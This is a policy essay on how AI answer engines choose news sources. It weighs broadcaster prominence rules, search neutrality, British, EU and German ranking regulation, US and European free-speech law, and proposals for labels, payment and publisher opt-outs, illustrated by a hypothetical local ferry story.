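
### What broadcasters could gain or lose

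Broadcasters would profit from the rule they propose, because prominence brings viewers, who bring advertising or, for the BBC, public support for the licence fee. In Britain, broadcasters' combined income from the licence fee and traditional television advertising has fallen by more than a quarter in real terms since 2016, according to Ofcom. A May paper from the Council of the EU (2026), where national ministers meet, lists sustainable revenue for the media among the benefits of prominence rules.

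This interest doesn't refute the argument, and some who make the argument don't share the interest. The UK government's *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media*, the press release that launched the Green Paper, includes statements of welcome from both ITV's chief executive and Demos, a think tank with no channels to promote. But the interest is a reason to check what the broadcasters' evidence measures. Curran pointed out that public service media are the most trusted news source in more than 90% of European countries and invest €22 billion a year in original content. Neither figure measures accuracy, though the EBU and the BBC have together studied errors in AI answers.

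A more serious objection is that a prominence rule without consent or payment could hurt the broadcasters themselves. If engines had to use listed sources, they would take more of the broadcasters' reporting, and most readers would get what they needed from the answer without visiting the broadcaster's site. Broadcasters told Ofcom they have the same fear about YouTube, that viewers will leave their apps for a platform that earns them less. Ofcom's figures suggest that a view on a social or video platform is worth much less to broadcasters than one on their own streaming service. The BBC also worries that people who don't notice who made a programme will undervalue the licence fee.

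Channel 4 says that putting full episodes on YouTube has brought it new audiences without drawing viewers away from its own service. But Channel 4 also has a deal that lets it sell the advertising around its programmes there, and a prominence rule on its own would not give broadcasters anything comparable in AI answers.

Supporters reply that visibility and fair terms must go together. In April, the EBU (2026) called for mandatory prominence and, as a separate priority, for action against unfair revenue sharing and restrictions on outbound links. A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, took a similar position in June. Its draft resolution, in Grippo (2026), *Growing threats to media pluralism and to the independence of the media*, calls for prominence across all platforms and criticises AI providers that make money from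 other people's content without fair payment.

The two demands conflict, however. If broadcasters can refuse consent, one holding out for a better price can keep its reporting out of the engine, even on the night the ferry loses power. If a must-offer duty removes that right, consent means little and the price becomes the main issue. A company that must both feature a source and pay for it has little to bargain with, so a regulator would probably end up settling the terms, as Ofcom can for television apps. The company's remaining option would be to block news, as Meta did in Canada.

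## The case for ranking all sources by the same rules

The broadcasters' proposal would make engines favour some outlets because of what those outlets are. Supporters of search neutrality want the same rules for everyone, with no special treatment for the search company itself or for those who pay. They developed the idea for lists of links, years before AI answers existed. Parts of it are now law in the EU, Germany and Britain, in a narrower form than its first supporters wanted.

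### From a shopping site to a principle

Adam and Shivaun Raff founded Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and Foundem dropped from the top three results to the seventies, while Yahoo and Microsoft kept ranking it near the top. According to *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023), the Raffs responded by starting the search neutrality movement. In 2009 the campaign defined search neutrality as having no editorial policy except to rank results by relevance.

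Drawing on the history of railways and telephones, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2009), in *Network Neutrality, Search Neutrality, and the Never-ending Conflict between Efficiency and Fairness*, wrote mainly about network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic on equal terms. He predicted that if this principle won, the same dispute would move to search, because a company like Google could become the new choke point. He advised governments to watch such companies and impose neutrality rules on them "when necessary".

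Odlyzko didn't say what those rules should contain, but one of his railway examples may be a useful guide. In 1829 the Stockton and Darlington Railway charged half a penny per ton per mile for coal leaving the region, fourpence for coal used locally and sixpence for general merchandise. It could charge different rates for different classes of cargo, but every shipper within a class paid the same rate.

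The legal scholars Bracha and Pasquale wanted regulation sooner. In *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), they argued for limiting search engines' ability to manipulate their results, and argued that American free-speech law allowed it. The law professor Eric Goldman, a critic, complained in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines* that they dealt mainly with deliberate, manual changes that suppress a particular website for illegitimate reasons. Pasquale later pointed out how hard such changes are to prove. In *dilemmas of domination google faces* (2009), he expected Google to say that neutral but private ranking practices had pushed the website Foundem far down its results, and he expected trade secrecy to stop anyone from checking.

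### Why there is no neutral order

Grimmelmann (2010) gave the best-known reply in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*. He found eight meanings of neutrality in the debate and argued that none of them would lead to sensible regulation. If neutrality means treating all websites alike, it defeats the purpose of a search engine, which is to distinguish between them. If it means returning the objectively correct results, somebody has to decide what is correct for users who want different things. If it means that established sites should keep their traffic, it protects those sites at the expense of users who would rather read something else.

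Grimmelmann said that Yahoo's high ranking of Foundem was Yahoo's opinion and Google had a different one, so the mistake could just as well be Yahoo's. He also expected the industry to end up controlling any regulator that tried to settle such questions. *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"* (Goldman, 2011) quotes him as writing that search neutrality would be born with "one foot already in the grave of regulatory capture".

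Phillips-Brown turns the objection into a more formal argument. Relevance has several dimensions, such as how directly a page addresses the subject, how much information it gives and how popular its topic is. One page can be more informative while another covers a more popular topic, and the idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each dimension should count. The search engine therefore has to use some other value to set the weights, so no ranking depends on relevance alone. For the Kelmouth ferry, the *Courier*'s investigation has the most information and the news agency's report has the widest circulation, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

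Knowing why a person is searching can settle some of these choices. A commuter who wants to know when the boat will be back needs a different page from a councillor who wants to know who is to blame. But many people search out of curiosity, and Phillips-Brown argues that curiosity doesn't determine the weights.

Choosing at random doesn't help either, because someone must decide what to choose among. Suppose sixteen pages cover the ferry: twelve copies of the agency report, plus one page each from the *Courier*, the broadcaster, the company and the forum. If an engine picks three pages, giving each page an equal chance, the *Courier* appears 19% of the time, and in 39% of answers all three links lead to the same agency text. If it picks three of the five separate accounts, giving each account an equal chance, the *Courier* appears 60% of the time.

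A fair procedure might still leave out the corrosion in the hull. Grimmelmann pointed out that asking a search engine to show people views different from their own is asking for something other than neutrality. A reader who wants the *Courier*'s account included because it contradicts the company's is asking for diversity, which applying identical rules to every page doesn't guarantee.

This does not excuse every bias. Phillips-Brown distinguishes values that complement relevance from values that override it. A search engine that favors local reporting when two pages are equally good is complementing relevance, and every engine has to use some values this way. No engine has to override relevance, for example by burying an exposé to protect a politician. A regulator can forbid overriding relevance like this without knowing the ideal order of results.

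### Three duties under one name

People use "neutrality" for at least three duties, and Grimmelmann's objections don't affect them equally.

A duty not to favour the company's own services holds up fairly well, because the regulator compares how Google treats its own page with how it treats a rival's equivalent, which is easier than judging all the pages on the web. Grimmelmann considered this a matter for competition law, and in his summary of the chapter (2011) he listed antitrust among the legitimate issues that search engines raise.

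He accepted, almost without reservation, a duty to disclose paid preference. As quoted in The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please*, he called disclosure of commercial ties that affect ranking "a standard, sensible policy response". This duty would still let a company sell a position as long as the company labels it.

His argument most weakens the duty to treat similar sources alike, because deciding whether the *Courier* and the news agency are similar already involves a judgement about journalism. He also defended special treatment of individual sites, because a search engine that could act only through general rules would be slow to punish spammers who found a loophole. The part of the duty that survives is a ban on ranking sources for bad reasons. An engine shouldn't mark down a newspaper for suing the company or refusing a contract, even if the paper didn't deserve a high place.

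Manne and Wright raise a more basic objection. They argue that the debate skipped the question of whether search bias comes from a market failure or does enough harm to justify regulation. European courts have since answered that question for shopping, but the evidence for news is still thin.

### What the law forbids now

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own comparison-shopping service in search results while demoting rivals such as Foundem. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. The court held that Google had broken the law in this market, given how much traffic it controlled and how it combined the display of its own service with the demotion of others. It did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own products. Publishers could cite the judgment as a precedent in a case about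 AI answers, but they would have to prove similar circumstances.

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act removes much of that burden. It forbids a designated "gatekeeper" to rank its own services above similar ones from other companies, and it requires transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions for ranking. In March 2025 the Commission told Google of its preliminary view that Google Search was breaking this rule. AI Overviews appear inside Google Search, so the article arguably covers them, for instance if an answer cited Google-owned YouTube over a better source elsewhere. The article doesn't cover chatbots whose providers the Commission hasn't designated for that service, which helps explain why the EBU and others asked for assistants to be designated.

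Of these rules, only Germany's was written specifically for journalism. Section 94 of its Interstate Media Treaty, in force since 2020, bans search engines and social networks from discriminating against news outlets whose visibility they strongly influence. A platform discriminates if it systematically departs from its own published criteria without good reason, or if the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically hinder an outlet. It is uncertain whether the ban covers AI answers, because they merge several articles into one text, and the section applies to "media intermediaries", which the treaty defines as services that present other people's journalism without combining it into a single offering.

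American regulators have been more reluctant. The Federal Trade Commission investigated search bias for several years and closed its case in 2013 without imposing a general duty of neutrality. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, proposes a limited "assistant neutrality" that would not regulate ranking. Assistants would have to name their sources, and people could easily change their phone's default assistant.

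The British rule is the most explicit about AI. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA impose conduct requirements on the company. It imposed one on fair ranking on 17 June 2026, and Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's factsheet *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The rule covers ordinary results, results within AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the position of AI features relative to other results, but not advertisements.

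The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to use "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". Google must ignore whether a publisher advertises with it, has any other commercial arrangement with it, has kept its content out of Google's AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. Google must also judge its own services by the criteria it applies to equivalent services from others, though new features can be exempt for up to six months.

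The list is compatible with Grimmelmann's objection because it bans particular reasons without prescribing an order. The word "objective" is more vulnerable to it. Some respondents asked the CMA to define the word by standards that outsiders could verify. In its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, the CMA replied that a plain reading was clear enough. Its interpretative notes give relevance, quality and user context as examples of acceptable criteria, but most of the disagreement about news begins with quality.

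Google (2026) says it gives its own products no special treatment. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, supported the rule's aims. But the rule defines a "publisher" as anyone who puts content on the web, so it protects the ferry company and the forum as much as the *Courier*.

A small paper would also find the rule hard to use. Google has to pass feedback on a major ranking change to the CMA only if at least 50 publishers send it within 30 business days. The CMA says this process isn't meant for complaints solely about one publisher's place relative to another's. The *Courier* would have that kind of complaint if it lost its citation to the news agency.

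The rule applies only to Google, not to ChatGPT or Perplexity. The CMA also left Google's chatbot, Gemini, out of the designation, so Google could face different duties for the same question about the ferry, depending on whether the resident typed it into Search or the Gemini app.

### Paying for one of three places

Unfair treatment usually moves an outlet down a few positions on a page of ten links, but it can remove the outlet altogether from an answer with three citations. Commercial deals between AI companies and publishers are therefore a more serious concern than they would be in ordinary search.

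By May 2025 several dozen publishers had licensing agreements with OpenAI or revenue-sharing agreements with Perplexity, while most news organisations had neither, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's *Journalism Zero* (2025). Brooker's *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (2026) reports that Google is also testing partnerships with websites whose content makes its AI answers fresher and more factual.

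The most direct evidence on placement is a leaked OpenAI presentation. In May 2024 the trade magazine *Adweek* reported that OpenAI was offering members of a "preferred publishers" programme priority placement in chat conversations and more prominent links. OpenAI said the report contained mischaracterisations and outdated information. The 2024 sales pitch explains why publishers without deals are suspicious, but it doesn't show what any signed contract promised or whether ChatGPT ranks partners higher today.

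Counting citations wouldn't settle the matter, because a licence can help an outlet without changing the ranking rules. Suppose the news agency has sold an AI company full access to its reports, while the *Courier* keeps its investigation behind a paywall. The engine can read the whole agency report but only the *Courier*'s first paragraph. It might apply the same rules to both and still score the agency higher on information because of the contract.

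In Britain, it will be unlawful for Google to rank a source higher because of a commercial agreement. The CMA said so at a meeting with publishers, according to its summary of the roundtable. When respondents later asked it to mention AI licences, it said the existing wording already covered them. The rule is less clear about advantages that come from access. The technology trade body CCIA (2026) argued that it should be permissible for publishers to be less visible in Google's AI features if they opt out of them, as a separate CMA requirement lets them do.

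### When the law also requires prominence

A prominence rule requires an engine to rank certain outlets higher because of their legal status. In Phillips-Brown's terms, it lets a public value override relevance whenever the listed source is not the best page on the subject. The engine would have to show the broadcaster's four sentences about the ferry even if its ordinary criteria ranked them eighth.

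Britain could end up imposing both duties on Google. The government's current prominence plan leaves out search, so the two don't yet overlap. If ministers extended the plan to AI Overviews, Google would have to favour listed sources under one law and apply non-discriminatory criteria under another. CCIA asked the CMA to make clear that its rule would not stop Google from meeting other regulators' expectations, but the notice issued in June has no such exception. Parliament could easily resolve the legal conflict by writing one into a new law, but publishers left off the list would then lose the equal treatment that the CMA had just promised them.

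The CMA's notice rule would also cause difficulty if ministers chose prominence only for emergencies. Google must give at least 15 business days' notice of any change that could shift rankings significantly and that it can explain. Because emergencies such as riots are hard to predict, Google would need to announce the system in advance and switch it on when one occurred.

A German court has dealt with a small version of this conflict. In 2020 the federal health ministry arranged for Google to show information from the ministry's health portal in a prominent box when people searched for an illness. NetDoktor, a commercial health site, sued, and in February 2021 a Munich court provisionally stopped the arrangement as a breach of competition law. The judges did not think that better health information outweighed the harm to other publishers and to the diversity of the media. They were ruling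 on a voluntary agreement, and a statute would be harder to challenge. Still, the ministry's case was much like the broadcasters', since both wanted reliable information on an important subject, from a public source, to appear where people look first.

Some people try to reconcile the two principles by basing the preference on published criteria. The law or the company would list the qualities that earn a source extra weight, such as original reporting, named authors and prompt corrections, and any outlet with those qualities would benefit. This is compatible with neutrality if the engine is openly designed for accuracy as well as relevance. Phillips-Brown gives an example from December 2016, when Google's top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page. The page was relevant to the question but false. A search engine designed to give true answers can demote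 such a page without being biased by its own standard.

Section 94 of the German treaty comes close to this model, since it holds intermediaries to the criteria they publish. It also guards against criteria that look general but in practice admit only a fixed set of sources. The broadcaster would meet a condition such as "regulated by Ofcom for impartiality", and the *Courier* could do nothing to meet it, whereas the *Courier* could meet "publishes corrections and names its reporters" within a week.

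The choice of criteria would still decide which sources ranked highest. A test based on how an outlet is run would probably pass the *Courier*, the agency and the broadcaster alike, and the engine would be left to choose among them by its own preferences. A test based on original reporting would put the *Courier* first, because it obtained the inspection report. That would serve the resident best, but software would have to recognise original reporting on each page. Publishing the exact weights would also help spammers to imitate original reporting, which is why the CMA does not expect Google to disclose information that could lead to manipulation.

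Open criteria would also give broadcasters only a fair chance at one of the three places, which is less than the binding obligation the EBU wants. If the broadcaster's page on the ferry stayed at four sentences, it would often fail to get a place.

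## The case against government-preferred sources

Many critics of prominence rules object mainly to the state writing the criteria for ranking sources. The US government raised this objection in September 2026, and technology companies, newspaper publishers and a former British media minister have made versions of it. All of them were responding to British plans that cover social media and video platforms but not AI assistants, so some of their arguments apply to answer engines better than others.

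### The American submission

The US government responded to the Green Paper in a document dated 2 September 2026 and posted on its London embassy's website. It asked Britain to "withdraw any plans to mandate that platforms algorithmically amplify government-preferred media", according to The Next Web's *The US asked Britain to drop its plan to promote trusted news*.

The main US free-speech argument is that people look at only part of a feed, so a law that moves some speakers up moves others down. For a speaker the government dislikes, the US said, the effect is "not meaningfully different than outright removal", and Washington would probably regard the measure as facilitating censorship. Tobitt (2026), in *US issues ‘censorship’ warning over UK plan to boost ‘public service’ news*, also reports US concern that independent journalists would lose readers because they lack the credentials the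 government considers trustworthy. The argument doesn't depend on an intent to censor, but a minister who can't order a newspaper to delete its articles could partly achieve the same effect by promoting its competitors.

The US also warned that authoritarian governments could cite a British law to justify more control over online content. The Next Web predicts that this argument will outlast the current dispute, because the law would set a precedent even if Britain never misused it. But authoritarian governments don't need a British precedent to impose such controls. Russia has required local apps on new devices since 2021, as the trade body CCIA points out. A British law would mainly make such rules easier to defend abroad.

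A third argument, that the plan could amount to "extraterritorial censorship" of Americans, is weaker. Arise News' *Trump Administration Slams UK Plan To Boost BBC Content On YouTube* quotes the US reasoning that a design change made for Britain might alter what people see elsewhere. Platforms already vary their results by country, so a British rule need not affect readers in the US. It would affect US newspapers' readers in Britain, however, because the definition of a recognised news publisher that ministers suggested as a starting point covers organisations based in the UK.

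The US asked the British government who would decide which outlets are trustworthy, whether the criteria would be public, and whether excluded outlets could appeal. It also asked what part media literacy organisations would play and what would stop officials' preferences from shaping the rankings.

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had already written to Nandy on 14 July. In his letter (House Judiciary Committee, 2026), he described the beneficiaries as outlets "either approved or explicitly operated by the U.K. government". The claim that the government operates them is wrong, since ministers don't run the BBC's journalism, ITV is a commercial company, and Channel 5 belongs to the American company Paramount. "Approved" is more accurate, since somebody with legal authority would have to decide who qualifies. Jordan made a better point about timing. The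 Green Paper stresses the need for trusted news during unrest, but that is also when a government cares most about how journalists cover it.

American companies would bear much of the plan's cost, and President Trump is suing the BBC for $10 billion, according to The Telegraph's *Congress warns British social media changes are an attack on free speech* (2026). Washington's motives are therefore mixed, but British critics with no stake in either matter share its main worry.

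### YouTube and the newspapers

YouTube objects on behalf of its video creators. In a post titled *The future of discovery*, Wheeldon (2026), the company's head of European public policy, argues that viewers decide what succeeds on YouTube and that forcing government-picked channels to the front would push everyone else back. Pedro Pina, who runs YouTube in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, repeated the argument at the Edinburgh TV Festival in August. He called visibility a "zero-sum game" and warned that a mandate could jeopardise future partnerships, according to Ravindran in *YouTube Says Somebody Has to Lose. Britain Is Fighting Back*. DCMS told Ravindran that it did not see prominence as zero-sum.

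CCIA (2026), whose members include video platforms, lists independent journalists, charities, universities, faith groups and local voices among those who would lose visibility. It also says viewers might skip or block channels they hadn't asked for, and so see them less than before. That risk is smaller in an AI answer, because readers can't skip a single source within a paragraph. A reader who distrusts the result can only ignore the whole answer or try another engine.

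The News Media Association's objection is more surprising, because many of the publishers it represents could qualify for prominence. On the day the Green Paper came out, the News Media Association (2026) called trusted journalism the antidote to misinformation but said that any regime had to support a diverse press. By the end of the consultation it was urging the government to use competition law instead, partly out of concern for press freedom. Most large British newspapers refuse to join Impress, the only press regulator with official recognition, and the association fears that ministers could make membership a condition of prominence. It called the plan "press regulation by the back door". The Press Recognition Panel, which gave Impress its status, told the government that the suggested definition of a news publisher was too broad because it doesn't require independent oversight. That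 is an argument for linking prominence to regulation, though ministers have not proposed doing so.

The association's commercial worry would apply directly to answer engines. A platform could comply most easily by promoting the BBC and ITV, so a newspaper might break a story and a broadcaster's version might get the prominence. In Kelmouth, the broadcaster could add a fifth sentence about the corrosion, credit the *Courier* in passing, and become the engine's listed source for the paper's discovery, and that one citation would meet the platform's obligation. If this happened often enough, newspapers would have less reason to pay for investigations, and broadcasters would have fewer to summarise.

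The association also did not expect prominence to earn publishers as much online as it does on television, where extra viewers raise the price of advertising. It said many people would read the headline without clicking, so the platform would keep the value. People rarely click on the links in AI answers, which suggests that these answers make the problem worse.

Widening the list would not settle the matter. InPublishing's *Government's prominence plans risk press freedom, warns News Media Association* reports that the association thinks a narrow definition would favour a few broadcasters and a broad one could be too weak to have any effect. Even the BBC, which would be on any list, suggested extending existing regimes, such as the one for digital markets, to improve transparency and attribution for many news providers. The National Union of Journalists worried about the state deciding who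 is trustworthy, but still wanted platforms to change their algorithms so that accurate, reputable reporting comes first.

### Forced carriage in American law

The First Amendment restrains American governments, not British ones. It would determine whether the United States could adopt a prominence rule for answer engines, and its case law sets out in detail when a government may force one speaker to carry another's speech.

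In 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' leader who was standing for the Florida legislature. A state law gave candidates equal space to reply to such attacks, and Tornillo demanded it. The US Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). It reasoned that editors who had to print a reply after every criticism would criticise less, so a law meant to widen debate would narrow it. The Court said that press responsibility, "like many other virtues", cannot be legislated, and held that the state may not take over editors' decisions about what to print, even to make coverage fairer.

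The Court took a different view of cable television. A 1992 law required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations, and Turner Broadcasting, the owner of CNN, challenged it. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, the Court decided in 1994 that the rule did not depend on what the stations said, so a less demanding test applied, and in 1997 it upheld the rule by five votes to four. Three facts mattered most. The cable operator controlled the wire into the home and could shut a station out. Congress had chosen stations by how they transmitted, regardless of their opinions. Viewers were unlikely to mistake a local station's programmes for the cable company's views.

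The rule also displaced very little programming. By 1997, 94.5% of the country's 11,628 cable systems had not dropped a single service to comply, and operators had met 87% of their obligations with previously empty channels.

How a citation duty compares with these cases depends on how much of the answer it controls. A duty to show a panel of links headed "From public service broadcasters" beside an answer the company writes freely would be fairly close to *Turner*. A duty to cite a listed source within the answer would make the company present someone else's page as support for its own sentences. A duty to use that source's facts would go further than Florida's law did, because the *Herald* would have printed Tornillo's reply under his name, whereas the engine would have to put the source's account into its own words.

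The other reasons for the *Turner* decision also apply weakly here. People can switch chatbots without installing a new cable, and although Google's hold on search is much stronger, the *Tornillo* court had already rejected the argument that concentrated ownership justified a right of reply. A test for "trustworthy" news would depend on the journalism rather than on how it is transmitted. Even in 1994, four justices thought Congress was judging content because it favoured broadcasters for their local news and public affairs programmes. An answer with three citations also has no equivalent of a cable system's empty channels. An American court would therefore probably strike down most citation duties, as the Supreme Court did Florida's right-of-reply law, provided that it regarded the answer as the company's own expression.

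That condition is still unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate users' posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional (Goldman, 2024). But a majority said that a platform arranging other people's posts under its own content standards is generally exercising the same kind of editorial right as a newspaper. The majority did not address algorithms that respond only to how users behave, according to JD Supra. McBrien (2024), a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that companies will have to work hard to show that other kinds of curation count as expression.

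Justice Barrett wrote that the First Amendment protects people's judgement when they decide what to remove and build an algorithm to carry out the decision. She was less sure about a company that hands the judgement to an AI model, which is closer to what answer engines do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* identifies three other justices with similar doubts. By this reasoning, a company that deliberately scores established newspapers higher has a good claim to protection. Its claim is weaker if its model favours the news agency over the *Courier* because of a tendency it acquired in training that nobody chose or noticed.

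### Article 10 in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain, protects the freedom to receive and impart information without interference by public authority. It allows more state restrictions than the First Amendment does. It expressly lets states license broadcasters, and it permits other restrictions if they have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and are necessary in a democratic society. A restriction is necessary only if it is proportionate, interfering no more than its aim justifies.

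Governments also have a positive duty under Article 10 to protect media pluralism. In a 1993 case against Austria's broadcasting monopoly, the European Court of Human Rights called the state the ultimate guarantor of pluralism, and in *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012) it said that states must create a legal framework that makes media pluralism effective. Supporters of prominence can argue that answer engines now need such a framework. But the duty also limits governments. In 2009 the Court found that Moldova had violated Article 10 by failing to protect its public broadcaster from political control. A law that guaranteed a politically controlled broadcaster a place in every answer would be hard to defend as pluralism.

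The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to cable in a 2007 case about Brussels. It accepted that protecting pluralism could justify must-carry rules, so long as the authorities chose channels by transparent, non-discriminatory criteria that broadcasters knew in advance.

Platforms also have rights under Article 10. In July 2025 the human rights court ruled that Russia had breached Google's freedom of expression. Russian courts had penalised the company for leaving up videos the authorities wanted removed and for refusing to restore the account of Tsargrad, a pro-Kremlin television channel. The penalties were enormous and Russia had purposes other than informing its public, so the ruling doesn't mean that every duty to carry a source breaches Article 10. But it suggests that a company could challenge a European prominence rule in its own name, as could a publisher left off the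 list.

A court would then ask how much the rule interfered and what it achieved. A rule that applied to a few kinds of question, let users switch it off, and relied on a list that ministers did not control would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. One that reserved most citations for named broadcasters on every subject would be much harder to justify, especially as Ofcom's evidence that these broadcasters leave people better informed is only correlational. British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with the Convention and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

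### Who is displaced, and who decides

The American comparison with removal exaggerates what happens in a feed. If a law reserved five posts in every hundred, unlisted sources would together lose at most 5% of the places, and many would only appear a little lower. But if it reserved one of an answer engine's three citations, unlisted sources could lose a third of the places, and the outlet that dropped out would not appear in the answer at all. A Kelmouth resident who had never heard of the *Courier* would be no better off than if the paper had been deleted. Unlike with removal, though, someone who knew to look for it could still find it.

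Requiring an engine to cite the broadcaster doesn't always displace another source, though. The rule changes nothing if the engine already cites the broadcaster, and otherwise the engine could add it as a fourth source and keep the other three. To that extent, DCMS is right to reject the zero-sum premise. But readers want short answers, so a company that has to include the broadcaster may well drop another source. It could drop the ferry company's statement or the *Courier*'s investigation, and a simple duty to cite listed sources wouldn't require it to keep the investigation.

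An engine without any prominence rule also displaces sources. CCIA acknowledges in *Concerns with the UK’s Efforts to Institute Preferences for Public Broadcasters* (2026) that the platforms it represents already show established broadcasters more often than audience engagement alone would justify. This is hard to reconcile with YouTube's claim that viewers decide. Google's higher bar for sources on sensitive subjects is also a preference, so the dispute is over whether the law may overrule the companies' choice.

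Companies are not obviously better than governments at choosing sources. Most of the five American questions could also be asked of Google or OpenAI, and a newspaper that an engine ignores usually has nowhere to appeal. American law can also protect bad choices. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a case by pro-democracy writers who said that Baidu, the Chinese search company, was hiding their work from American users on Beijing's behalf. The judge held that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice of results, much as it protects a newspaper's editorial choices.

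But a state's list is more dangerous for two reasons. First, it would apply to every engine at once. The systems that Huang and colleagues compared relied on quite different sites, so an outlet that one engine overlooks may turn up in another. Second, news outlets report on governments. If the Kelmouth inspection report had blamed the ministry that certifies ferries, the government would have a reason to prefer sources that hadn't read the report.

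Nandy told the Commons that the plan was "not about promoting Government narratives or only the BBC" and that local and national publishers should benefit as well, according to Hansard's *Media Green Paper* (2026). An independent regulator and a list based on published criteria would put some distance between ministers and individual stories, but political pressure would remain. During the same exchange, a Labour MP urged Nandy to consider "reining in GB News", a right-leaning channel, according to a peer's account in the Lords Hansard. One backbencher's remark isn't policy, and the peer said that Nandy sidestepped it. But a later minister who agreed with the MP could use a prominence list to act on the suggestion.

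### Why television is an imperfect precedent

Supporters can reply that Britain has required prominence for public service channels for more than twenty years, and its newspapers have stayed free, partisan and often hostile to the government. Broadcasters at the top of the programme guide regularly embarrass ministers. If official preference inevitably led to censorship, Britain should have seen more of it by now.

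John Whittingdale, the Conservative minister responsible for the Media Act 2024, accepts that record but opposes extending prominence rules to online news. In the September debate published as *Media Green Paper*, he said the Act "simply maintained" the broadcasters' visibility as viewers moved to smart TVs. He called a plan for an official body to identify trusted news providers and influence where they appear in people's feeds "a very dangerous extension of Government interference".

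Prominence works differently in an answer engine than on a television, partly because of design. CCIA describes a television's home screen as regulated shelf space, where a favoured app takes up a tile and leaves the contents of every other app alone. A viewer who dislikes the BBC can skip its tile in first position and choose the app beside it. In an answer engine, a preference applied at an early stage can change what the answer says, and the reader never sees what it replaced. CCIA says it knows of no comparable democracy that requires prominence for chosen news providers inside recommendation systems, so there is no track record to ease these concerns.

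Television rules also never ranked broadcasters against newspapers. The national broadcaster could have the first channel on every television in Kelmouth without displacing the *Courier* from the newsagent's counter. But in an AI answer about the ferry, the two compete for the same three citations.

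## The case for disclosure, payment and user choice

A government can also change how answer engines treat the news without telling them which outlets to favour. Under this fourth position, companies would keep control of the ranking but would have to show the sources behind each answer, pay the publishers whose work they use, and let readers choose their sources.

In November 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that well-meaning intervention can undermine the media's independence, according to *Communications and Digital Select Committee publishes report on future of news* by the technology law society SCL. The committee preferred measures that help news providers support themselves, such as tax breaks for hiring local reporters and legislation to help publishers reach deals with AI firms.

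In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank, asked the government for standard labels on AI news, fair payment through collective licences, and public funding for independent news. It had put 100 news queries to four AI tools and found that they relied on a narrow set of outlets. IPPR explained in *Revealed* (2026) that commercial terms help determine what readers see, since the *Guardian* has a licensing agreement with the company behind ChatGPT, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its work.

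*From Crisis to Renewal*, published by the European think tank interface in April 2026, proposes a similar programme. Two of its three authors work at IPPR, so it isn't an independent endorsement, but it adds an order of priority. Competition law comes first because regulators can use it against Google soonest, followed by labels and funding. Interface would judge the results by whether summaries send more readers to publishers, cite a wider range of outlets and make fewer errors.

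### Labels on answers

IPPR's "nutrition labels", named after the ones on food, would use the same format on every engine to show readers where an answer came from and how it was shaped. The label proposed by interface would show which kinds of source the engine used. For the ferry question, a hypothetical label might list one company statement, one public broadcaster, one news agency and no local newspapers. A Kelmouth resident could see from this label that the local paper was missing, which three links alone wouldn't show.

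Critics may object that few people would read a label, since few open the links in AI answers. Supporters can reply that a label sits in the answer and needs no click. It is unclear whether readers would act on it, since someone who wants to know when the boat will run again has little reason to study a list of source types. Labels might matter more to people who read many of them. The *Courier*'s editor, for example, could collect a month of labels and see whether the engine ever uses local papers. That would be useful because an AI tool's choice of sources can change overnight, according to a summary of IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026).

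Deciding which sources belong on the label is harder. The CMA's draft guidance on its rules for Google referred to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that this was hard to determine and might force it to show dozens of irrelevant sources. The CMA dropped the phrase, partly because of the technical difficulty. A label that lists every cited page avoids the problem but can mislead, because an engine may cite a page, such as the forum thread, and use little or nothing from it.

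Interface also makes the stronger claim that including and labelling public service media guarantees trustworthy results. That is wrong, because an engine can misreport a good source, and interface itself cites research in which assistants often misrepresented the news.

### What a publisher can now refuse

Until this year, a British publisher that wanted to appear in Google's ordinary results had no separate way to keep its pages out of AI Overviews. The CMA changed that on 3 June 2026 with the first conduct requirement it has imposed on any company (*Publisher Conduct Requirement*, 2026).

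Google must now let publishers withhold their content from training, which means using it to build or adjust a model, and from grounding, which means drawing on it while writing an answer. Both controls cover AI features inside Search and other products such as the Gemini assistant. Google must not rank publishers lower in ordinary results for refusing, or retaliate against them outside the UK.

Within Search, a publisher must be able to withhold a whole directory or a single page from grounding. The *Courier* could keep its ferry investigation out of AI Overviews and leave its events listings in. Google argued that page-level control would require constant, costly re-crawling of sites, but the CMA had seen no evidence of this.

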